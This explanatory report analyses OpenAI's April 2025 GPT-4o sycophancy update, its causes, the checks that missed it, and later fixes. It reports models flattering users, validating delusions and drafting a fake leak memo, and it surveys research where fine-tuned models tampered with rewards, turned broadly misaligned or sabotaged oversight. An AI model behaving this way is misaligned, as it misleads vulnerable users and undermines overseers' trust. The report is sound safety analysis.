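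Users' thumbs ratings of GPT-4o probably favored agreement in personal conversations, but perhaps only weakly or not at all in technical ones. The strength of this preference is unknown. OpenAI could estimate it from data it already has by comparing how often users gave a thumbs-up to answers that endorsed a clear mistake and to answers that corrected one.

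## Why did the change show up in so many kinds of conversation?

After OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up clicks, GPT-4o flattered people, supported bad plans, validated delusions and encouraged anger. Each click rated a single answer, but the change appeared across conversations that had little in common except that the user might have wanted approval. There are three plausible explanations for such a broad change, and more than one may be right.

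The simplest explanation is that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback also came from many kinds of conversation. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". If users rated agreement higher in each kind of conversation, training would have increased agreement in each, without the model having to generalize from one to another. The change should then be largest where users favored agreement most, and absent where they preferred correction.

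Another possibility is that the model learned a general tendency to please users. Rewards for praising essays, for example, might also have made it more likely to endorse a delusion, even if nobody had rated an answer about one. If so, it would have been sycophantic even in conversations that the thumbs data did not cover.

The change could also have appeared in so many kinds of conversation because the update weakened an existing restraint. OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. If GPT-4o already tended to please users and that signal discouraged the tendency in every kind of conversation, diluting the signal would have made sycophancy increase in all of them, almost regardless of what the new reward favored. As in the worked example, though, dilution alone could not have made the model more sycophantic than it was before reinforcement learning.

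### Does a warmer manner bring agreement with it?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier style changes what a model says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, they fine-tuned five models on real chatbot conversations, after rewriting each answer to sound warmer while trying to keep its content. The models were Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, two versions of Llama and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

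The researchers then tested each original model and its warm version with 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia.

The average gap was 7.4 points on plain questions but 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user added a false belief, such as that the capital of France was London, and 12.1 when the message contained a false belief and an emotional cue.

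Fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the damage. When the researchers trained three of the models, including GPT-4o, on cold rewrites of the same conversations, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often.

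These results suggest that users' clicks may have rewarded a warm manner in GPT-4o, which may also have made it agree with users more. Meta's reward for heart reactions did make answers more cheerful. But the warm rewrites that Ibrahim and colleagues used for training included validating language, so their models may have learned some of the agreement directly from those examples. The researchers also trained the models to copy answers, whereas OpenAI used the clicks as a reward.

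Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with reinforcement learning. They had a language model grade answers from Llama 3.2 3B, using instructions that emphasized or suppressed a value such as empathy or supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher in the versions trained with emphasized values. But the researchers had deliberately picked values that made the grader favor sycophantic answers. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so rewarding kindness does not always lead to sycophancy.

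### Can narrow training change a model's whole character?

Researchers have seen the effects of training spread much further than from warmth to agreement. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on easy forms of sycophancy and specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) sometimes also tampered with their rewards.

More recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads to bad behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans,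 while the original GPT-4o never did.

The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that a model responds to both the content of the answers it learns from and the apparent intent behind them. If so, a model that learned to flatter people about their essays might also flatter them about other things.

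Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got a similar result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, when a grader gave OpenAI's o3-mini high scores for inaccurate answers. This is closer to the April update, because a score contains much less information than an example answer. Wang and colleagues think the scores may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

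The researchers examined GPT-4o's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into millions of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable idea. They found that several of the features that became more active after the bad training resembled misaligned characters. The strongest was a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed the misalignment.

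*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning amplified features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of the important features, they kept finding stories about villains. The models had apparently learned these characters in pretraining, and a little narrow training was enough to bring them out.

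Pretraining text also contains many courtiers, salesmen and yes-men, so something similar could happen with sycophancy. But the training data in most of these experiments were uniformly bad, whereas most thumbs-up clicks presumably go to decent answers. Wang and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

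### Is there a single disposition to please?

Researchers can look for a trait such as sycophancy inside a model without a sparse autoencoder. They collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

w = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The result, w, is a direction in the model's activations. Adding a multiple of w as the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated this method and used it to monitor and adjust traits, including sycophancy.

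A model may have several separate tendencies to please, even if a single vector can represent sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. Their examples were simple, such as a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for both kinds of agreement. In Qwen3-30B, strengthening either praise or agreement with false claims hardly affected the other. Two smaller models behaved similarly.

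This makes the simplest form of the general-disposition explanation less likely. If GPT-4o worked the same way, rewarding compliments alone would not automatically have led it to endorse delusions. But Vennemeyer and colleagues changed one direction at a time by hand, while training can change many at once. If the answers that users liked often contained both praise and agreement, rewarding those answers could easily have strengthened both.

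Training on sycophantic answers can certainly affect behavior other than sycophancy. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, one of which consisted of blatantly sycophantic answers. They then tested the models for bad behavior outside the subject of their training, and measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

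shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

After the sycophancy training, behaviors other than sycophancy, including deception, hallucination and dangerous advice, shifted by an average of 0.33. That is a large effect, enough to take a behavior from 10% of answers to about 40%. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed. However, the sycophancy training answers were much more uniformly sycophantic than thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would be.

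The best evidence that sycophancy can appear in situations missing from the training data comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data. The researchers asked the model factual questions it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a message such as "That's wrong!" The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

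Those pairs did not obviously teach the model to give in to users. Only 11 examples, or 0.004% of the data, involved a user correcting a fact, and in none of them did the model wrongly back down. Much of the effect came from pairs in which a large, rather sycophantic model wrote the preferred answer and a small, less sycophantic one wrote the rejected answer. When the researchers swapped the labels on these pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. The trained model had learned a difference between these two models that was almost impossible to see in any single example.

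Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data do not pair answers from two teachers, so the same mechanism may not have operated in GPT-4o. But the experiment weakens the argument that the thumbs reward must have covered every situation in which the April update was sycophantic.

### What did the goblins show?

In the closest case from OpenAI's own training, its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

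OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but it also changed answers to other prompts. As creature words became more common in the Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt.

The habit remained much weaker outside the Nerdy personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as other answers. If GPT-4o's sycophancy spread in this way, it should have been strongest in the kinds of conversation where users had rewarded it, and present but weaker elsewhere.

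OpenAI said a habit can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because it sometimes reuses its models' answers as training examples. It found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality but used the words more than its predecessor did. OpenAI also used answers from existing models to fine-tune GPT-4o, so flattery in one version might have contributed to flattery in the next. This could explain why the March version was already too eager to please, but OpenAI has not said that it happened.

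A verbal habit probably spreads more easily than bad judgment. Hardly anything in training would have discouraged the model from occasionally mentioning goblins in an ordinary chat, but several of OpenAI's other rewards, such as those for correctness and safety, should have discouraged it from praising someone who had stopped taking medication.

### Does the spread grow with model size?

If larger models generalize more from what they learn, a narrow reward could become riskier as models improve. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but rates of about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation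 between model size and misalignment was 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on medical data.

In another 2026 paper, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, researchers repeatedly trained much smaller models, from the Qwen3 family, on their own outputs, produced with the cue "Excellent", and measured how they handled harmful prompts. Misalignment increased more with each step up in size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, partly because the smaller models complied with harmful requests more often to begin with, which left less room for change.

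Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among their eight models, which ranged from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The most susceptible had 14 billion, and the two newest, with 27 billion and 31 billion, changed least. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth reduced accuracy in models of every size they tried. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson in which larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, seemed slightly less prone to emergent misalignment, though the result was not statistically significant.

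These findings are compatible if size matters mainly above the range that Domingues and colleagues tested. That would fit the threshold of about 200 billion parameters, but the threshold is based on very few models. Differences in training may matter just as much. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late, after a model had mostly learned its task. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned. Betley and colleagues were less optimistic about early stopping after observing how a 32-billion-parameter model changed during training.

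Model size matters less for the April update than it might seem, because Betley et al., Wang et al., and Ibrahim et al. all saw the effects of training spread beyond the behavior being trained in GPT-4o itself.

### Was GPT-4o already inclined to please?

The weakened-restraint explanation requires that the model already tended toward sycophancy before the thumbs reward, which is quite likely. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked several open models through training and found that sycophancy was already well established after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often changed it little. The four most sycophantic datasets for each model were all used in supervised fine-tuning.

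Blank and colleagues found that preference training had a much larger effect in OLMo-3-7B. But in Tülu-3-8B, another open model they tested, the original preference training had slightly reduced sycophancy. Evidently preference training can strengthen or weaken an existing tendency, depending on the data.

Sycophancy may start early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a sycophancy direction in the activations of a base model trained on only 210 billion tokens, about 1.4% of its eventual total. Adding this direction to a finished chat model raised its sycophancy score by about 16 points. So models seem to represent the difference between pleasing and not pleasing a user long before they are trained on user feedback.

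It is less clear that removing a restraint is enough to release such a tendency. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the work by Wang and colleagues, examined features that became less active after training on bad advice. Restoring one of them, which was closely tied to GPT-4o's usual role as an assistant, reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. But suppressing the most protective features in the original GPT-4o often had only a limited effect, while adding a misaligned persona readily made it misaligned. The broad change in those models therefore seems to have needed an active push toward misalignment as well as a loss of protection. Sycophancy may not need that push, since ordinary chatbots show it far more often than malice.

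### Which explanation fits GPT-4o best?

The simplest explanation for most of what users saw is that the feedback signal was broad. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from the same wide range of conversations in which the model later misbehaved, and people tend to prefer agreement when they ask about their own conduct. If users directly rewarded flattery and support for bad plans, that is enough to explain both.

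Weaker restraint from the primary reward signal probably made the change larger. OpenAI, which could see the reward scores, believed that this restraint had weakened, and the March version's flattery suggests that the tendency was already there. But if that had been the whole problem, other qualities that depended on the primary signal should have suffered too, and OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. Those results are only weak evidence against this explanation, because other rewards may have protected those qualities.

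GPT-4o's validation of delusions is the hardest part of the change to explain by user ratings alone, because few users tell a chatbot that they hear radio signals through the walls, and fewer still rate the answer. The behavior probably generalized from more ordinary conversations, but this may have happened in a reward model rather than in GPT-4o. If OpenAI trained such a model on user ratings, as Lambert infers, the model had to score unfamiliar answers by their resemblance to familiar ones. It might have given a high score to "I am so proud of you" in a conversation about psychosis because users had liked similar words after a graduation. GPT-4o would then have received a direct reward for the bad answer, even though no user had ever approved of one like it.

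OpenAI could tell the explanations apart by retraining the model in two ways. One run would train the thumbs reward only on conversations about users' writing and apply it only to those conversations, while keeping the primary reward signal at full strength. The other run would weaken the primary signal as much as the April update did, but replace the thumbs reward with one unrelated to agreement. The table shows how each run should affect sycophancy if only one explanation is true.

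| Explanation | Thumbs reward for writing only | Neutral reward, diluted primary signal |
|---|---|---|
| Broad signal | Rises only in conversations about writing | No change |
| General disposition to please | Also rises in conversations about health, anger and delusions | No change |
| Weakened restraint | No change | Rises in all kinds of conversation |

In the run with the writing reward, the researchers would have to check that scores on the primary signal had not fallen the way helpfulness scores did in Meta's experiment. A mixed result is also likely, with sycophancy rising a lot in conversations about writing and slightly elsewhere, as the goblins did. The size of the smaller rise would show how much of the April change came from generalization.

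OpenAI could look for clues without retraining anything. Its researchers already have a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o, so they could use it to compare the activations of the March version and the April update on the same prompts. If features for flattery or eagerness to please were more active in the April update even when a user only wanted to convert miles to kilometers, that would suggest a general change in character.

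## Why did the checks before release not stop it?

According to OpenAI's post of May 2, a new version goes through four kinds of check: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, expert spot checks and small A/B tests. During the spot checks, some staff noticed that something was wrong with the April update. OpenAI could have held it back on that basis, without knowing what had changed GPT-4o, but launched it because the other results looked good.

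### What did the offline evaluations measure?

An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, without live users. OpenAI had such tests for math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and it used the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.

Math and coding tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, since a model can solve an equation correctly and still praise a terrible business plan. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer and found that they mostly matched the originals on standard tests but made more mistakes when a user stated a false belief.

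More surprisingly, the tests of behavior also looked good. OpenAI has not published them, but a test can reveal inappropriate agreement only if some prompts come from users who are wrong and the grader penalizes answers that agree with them. A set of ordinary requests would contain few such prompts. The grading could also have favored flattery. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often scored agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them, and an automated judge of usefulness might have the same bias. OpenAI later conceded that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior".

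### Why did the safety evaluations miss it?

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI had aimed them mostly at malicious users seeking help to do direct harm, for whom the main question is whether the model refuses. The user who announced that they had stopped taking their medication wasn't asking for anything forbidden and was the person most at risk. A model can also become more sycophantic without becoming less likely to refuse, as the warm models did.

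OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. These checks most closely resembled the worst exchanges that users posted, and the company has not explained why the update passed them. The test prompts may have asked for information, whereas users in the alarming exchanges announced a decision and sought approval. The model may also have handled most such conversations well, since a few screenshots can't establish how often it failed.

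OpenAI reserved other safety work for its most advanced models. It checked them for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and had people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior (red teaming). It also had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block a release.

Jessica Hullman's *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) calls it rather naive to treat a model's personality as separate from its safety, given public evidence that chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods. Hullman wonders whether OpenAI overlooked the change partly because it didn't want to see ChatGPT as a source of emotional support, which fits badly with the idea of a superhuman reasoner. That is speculation, though OpenAI did admit that personal advice had not been a primary focus. Hullman also acknowledges that the problem is easier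 to see in hindsight, because the effects of a new tone are harder to predict than those of giving someone specific dangerous information.

### The missing sycophancy test

OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec had a section against it. The version then in force ruled out even white lies meant to make someone feel better (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, and the model breaks the rule by replying that it is sure she will. The document gives acceptable and unacceptable answers to many such questions, so OpenAI had already written some of the material for a test.

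Other researchers had also published tests. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions from users who first described themselves and their views, for instance as liberal or conservative, and counted how often the answer matched what that user would probably want to hear. Larger models did this more, and reinforcement learning from human feedback did not remove the tendency. The questions were largely about politics and philosophy, so they might not have caught extravagant praise for an outline. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published tests in which users asked for feedback on their own writing, which were closer to what went wrong in April.

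OpenAI was aware of the issue. It was researching mirroring (a model's copying of the user's manner or views) and emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees were also already working on sycophancy evaluations, and that the company decided to speed up this work after the rollback.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he argues that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy" and that without them it didn't know its model wasn't following the company's own goals. Before the rollback was complete, he told Goldman that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. He also hoped that OpenAI would write a test for every goal in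 the Model Spec.

The criticism is fair, because OpenAI had already identified this failure and written a rule against it. But Adler also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown. For a test to stop the release, OpenAI would have needed to decide how much sycophancy was too much, at a time when the March version was already too eager to please, and to let a bad score block the launch. If OpenAI had treated sycophancy the way it treated hallucination, a bad result could have been one poor score among many good ones.

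### Why was the A/B test circular?

Once OpenAI believed a new version was an improvement, it gave that version to a small number of users and compared them with people on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the April update seemed to like it.

But OpenAI had just trained the model with a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the reward worked as intended, those ratings would improve whether the model had become more useful or only more flattering. A good result on that measure mainly confirmed that training had produced the behavior it rewarded.

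Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. The odds that a model is better, as opposed to merely more flattering, should change as follows:

odds after the test = odds before × P(good result | better) / P(good result | more flattering)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better model and a more flattering one each have an 80% chance of a good test result. The ratio of those chances is 1, so the result shouldn't change anyone's mind about which kind of model it is. Now suppose that independent experts review a sample of the advice, and that a better model would pass 80% of the time but a more flattering one only 20%. A pass would multiply the odds that the model is better, rather than more flattering, by 4.

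The A/B test could still have caught problems other than the one here. It could have shown that the new version was slow, that users disliked answers the reward had scored highly, or that the reward predicted clicks badly outside the training data.

Side-by-side choices and return visits were less circular, because OpenAI hasn't said it trained the update on either. But they were probably also biased toward flattery. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, affirmation raised both ratings and people's willingness to return. If flattery improves all three measures, good results on all three are much weaker evidence than they seem.

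### What could a short test with averages miss?

Some effects of flattery take time to appear. Goldman enjoyed ChatGPT's praise before she began to distrust it, and a user who follows bad advice about a job or a relationship may not learn the result for months. OpenAI has not published how long the A/B test ran, but it admitted in its first post that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

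OpenAI had already shown that it could run longer studies. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and also analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. More use is therefore a doubtful sign of success, although the finding doesn't prove that heavy use harmed people, since those who are already lonely may turn to a chatbot more often.

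An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an A/B test gave the new version to 100,000 people, a plausible number, and half of all users normally return on a given day. About 70 of those 100,000 people would belong to this group. Even if all 70 had been daily visitors and quit, the return rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. With another 100,000 people on the old version, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.2 points between the two versions' return rates.

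Harm to users might even count in the new version's favor if it made them use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged in the spring and summer of 2025, and who used it for many hours every day. In the usage figures, they would have looked like satisfied customers. OpenAI was unlikely to find them by other means, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

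The vulnerable group may also be larger than 0.07%. Mental health professionals told the Times that the users most at risk included people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. A group of that size could affect an average, but only if its members reacted to the flattery by clicking thumbs-down or leaving.

### Two accounts of the launch decision

The spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", did better than the other tests. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk at length with each new version and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and in line with the company's values. OpenAI created this check to catch things that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. OpenAI and the New York Times both report that some of these designers had doubts about the update, but the two accounts differ on how clearly the designers identified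 the problem.

| | OpenAI's post of May 2 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Some expert testers | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, according to one of its members |
| What they said | The model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style | HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language |
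| Whether they identified sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it, according to three employees |
| What favored a launch | Good evaluations and positive signals from users | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |

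Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI may not have counted discussions on Slack, its internal chat service, as hands-on testing, so a tester could have complained about sycophancy there and written only "tone" in a formal report. The Times article places the channel before the release but gives no date. Some of the messages might have been about GPT-4o in general, which would fit OpenAI's remark that staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

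OpenAI's post leaves the impression that a few testers had a vague feeling and nobody knew what it meant, whereas the Times reported that the responsible team could describe the fault and had a name for it. The Times version is probably closer to what happened, because it draws on several employees' accounts and includes a specific complaint that matches what users saw days later. Those employees may have wanted credit for having been right, but OpenAI also had a reason to play down the warning. A complaint about over-the-top validation is a complaint about sycophancy, even if the person making it calls it a matter of tone.

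The order of the checks may also have mattered. In the Times account, HH had already beaten the other candidates in the A/B test when Model Behavior objected to it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision. OpenAI's leaders had also received a different kind of warning in March, when people began emailing Altman about incredible conversations in which ChatGPT had shed light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

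OpenAI's internal messages from April 2025 could settle much of the disagreement, and investigators may eventually see them. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

### Should a hunch stop a release?

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the spot checks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to give the expert testers something close to a veto. Mowshowitz argued that if the testers agree a model feels wrong, the company should at least find out why before launching it, and anyone who still wants to launch should have to convince them. OpenAI has since promised that qualitative warnings can block a release.

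The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that hunches like this are often wrong. Lambert points out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about one. Testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release, and nearly all of them apparently looked strong. Researchers make progress by improving measurable scores, so they find it risky to reject a good result because of a feeling. Hullman has a similar doubt about experts, who may notice subtle changes that benchmarks miss. Their sense of what is appropriate could differ from person to person and shift as they get used to new models, so it may be a poor guide to how risky an update is.

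An example with invented numbers shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they object to 4 of the 5 faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones. An update they object to then has only a 17% chance of having a serious fault. A company that canceled every such update would cancel about five sound ones for each faulty one.

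Even a 17% chance of a grave fault is a good reason to wait a few days when hundreds of millions of people will get the update. That is more than three times the chance before anyone objected. The successful A/B test should not have lowered it much, because a flattering model would have passed too. OpenAI still treated the test as an answer to the testers' worry.

OpenAI could have tested the complaint before deciding whether to launch. If the Times account is right, the testers had described a specific problem that others could check. A few employees could have written a hundred prompts in the voice of users with bad plans or false beliefs, run them through HH and the March version, and compared how often each one agreed, all in perhaps a day. This kind of check is the most persuasive part of Mowshowitz's proposal, and it would be worth running even if expert testers are wrong most of the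 time. A permanent veto is harder to defend, since a small team with fixed tastes could block changes that most users would rightly welcome.

Lambert also says the new model may have been a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have measured the average correctly, and the mistake was to release the model based on that average. Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, typically because the company is measuring the wrong thing.

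### Are return visits a good measure of success?

In early 2023, OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT, when Turley brought in an audience-measurement company that OpenAI has since bought. Turley told the Times that the tracking was controversial. Until then, employees had cared mostly about whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it mattered if anyone used it.

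OpenAI set out its defense in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), which rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI does track how many people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It also argues that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will want to subscribe long term.

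This argument has some merit. Coming back to ChatGPT takes more commitment than clicking a thumbs button, and return rates cover nearly all users, while very few users rate an answer. Return rates should work fairly well for tasks in which users can check the result. A programmer whose code keeps failing will probably try another chatbot, even if ChatGPT was kind about the failures.

Whether users return is a much less reliable measure when they can't tell good advice from bad. If ChatGPT wrongly reassures someone about a quarrel, they may feel better and come back the next day. Someone with a delusion may return because no one else takes it seriously. Good advice can lower the return rate, for example by persuading a person to call a doctor or a friend instead. Daily returns are probably the worst version of the measure because they favor habitual use, and someone who needs help with a tax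 form only twice a year may be just as satisfied.

OpenAI partly accepted this in the same statement, writing that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", but it kept the old measure too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

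## Did going back to the earlier version end the problem?

The rollback removed the April update, but ChatGPT remained sycophantic because OpenAI had restored the March version, one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. The restored model was probably "more balanced" than the April update, as OpenAI claimed. In the same post, OpenAI said it was still testing new fixes, so it evidently did not think the rollback was enough.

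On May 8, Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, publicly asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed". The best test would have been to give the restored version and the April update the same prompts, but by then only OpenAI could run the April update. If OpenAI kept the new system prompt, which told the model to avoid flattery, the restored version may also have behaved differently than it had in March.

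Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the change in ChatGPT's character to a series of updates in early 2025, not just the April one. ChatGPT began telling users that it understood them and that their ideas were brilliant. It offered to help people talk to spirits or build a force field vest. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the strange emails Altman received in March had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". By that account, the rollback returned ChatGPT to a state that had already worried OpenAI's leaders.

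### Was GPT-5 less sycophantic?

OpenAI made a more substantial change in August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default model. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026), an article on a Hungarian technology site, gives the company's own figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site of benchmark results, lists the last two figures as preliminary.

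The 14.5% figure probably overstates how often ordinary users encountered flattery, since a targeted test normally uses prompts that invite it. The figures from real use give only relative changes, so a 75% drop could mean a fall from 8% of answers to 2%, or from 0.8% to 0.2%.

Measuring sycophancy in live use was still a clear improvement on the April A/B test, which had mostly measured whether users were pleased. But if OpenAI also used scores from the same kind of grader as a reward when it trained GPT-5, a good result would partly show that GPT-5 had learned to satisfy the grader, much as good thumbs ratings in April partly showed that GPT-4o had learned to get thumbs-up clicks.

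By the release of GPT-5, OpenAI had also set itself a standard for reducing sycophancy. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that all of the personalities users could choose from "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy".

Independent researchers also found an improvement, though a less reassuring one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, each 20 turns long. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Research assistants copied its messages by hand into the ordinary ChatGPT window for half of the conversations, and the other half went through the API. The study used the same 14 opening prompts for each model and access method.

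Two research assistants graded every answer for four good behaviors, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. In the ChatGPT window, GPT-4o's average score for bad behavior was three times as high as GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher for good behavior.

This study tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI still offered well after the rollback, so the model's answers show that the rollback had not solved the problem. In one conversation about vaccines, it offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials. It then wrote that the memo read "like a real internal leak" and suggested adding a fake official denial.

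Kirgis and colleagues also report that GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. The average is weighted by strength, so a score near 1 could mean only mild praise in every answer, or strong praise in only every third one. But GPT-5 was more likely to flatter the simulated user than to push back, which is a poor result in conversations about delusions.

GPT-4o suggested getting help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on, with a peak near the end. Their rates over whole conversations were similar, so a test that only counted referrals would not have shown this difference. GPT-5's pattern seems much better for someone whose delusion is getting worse.

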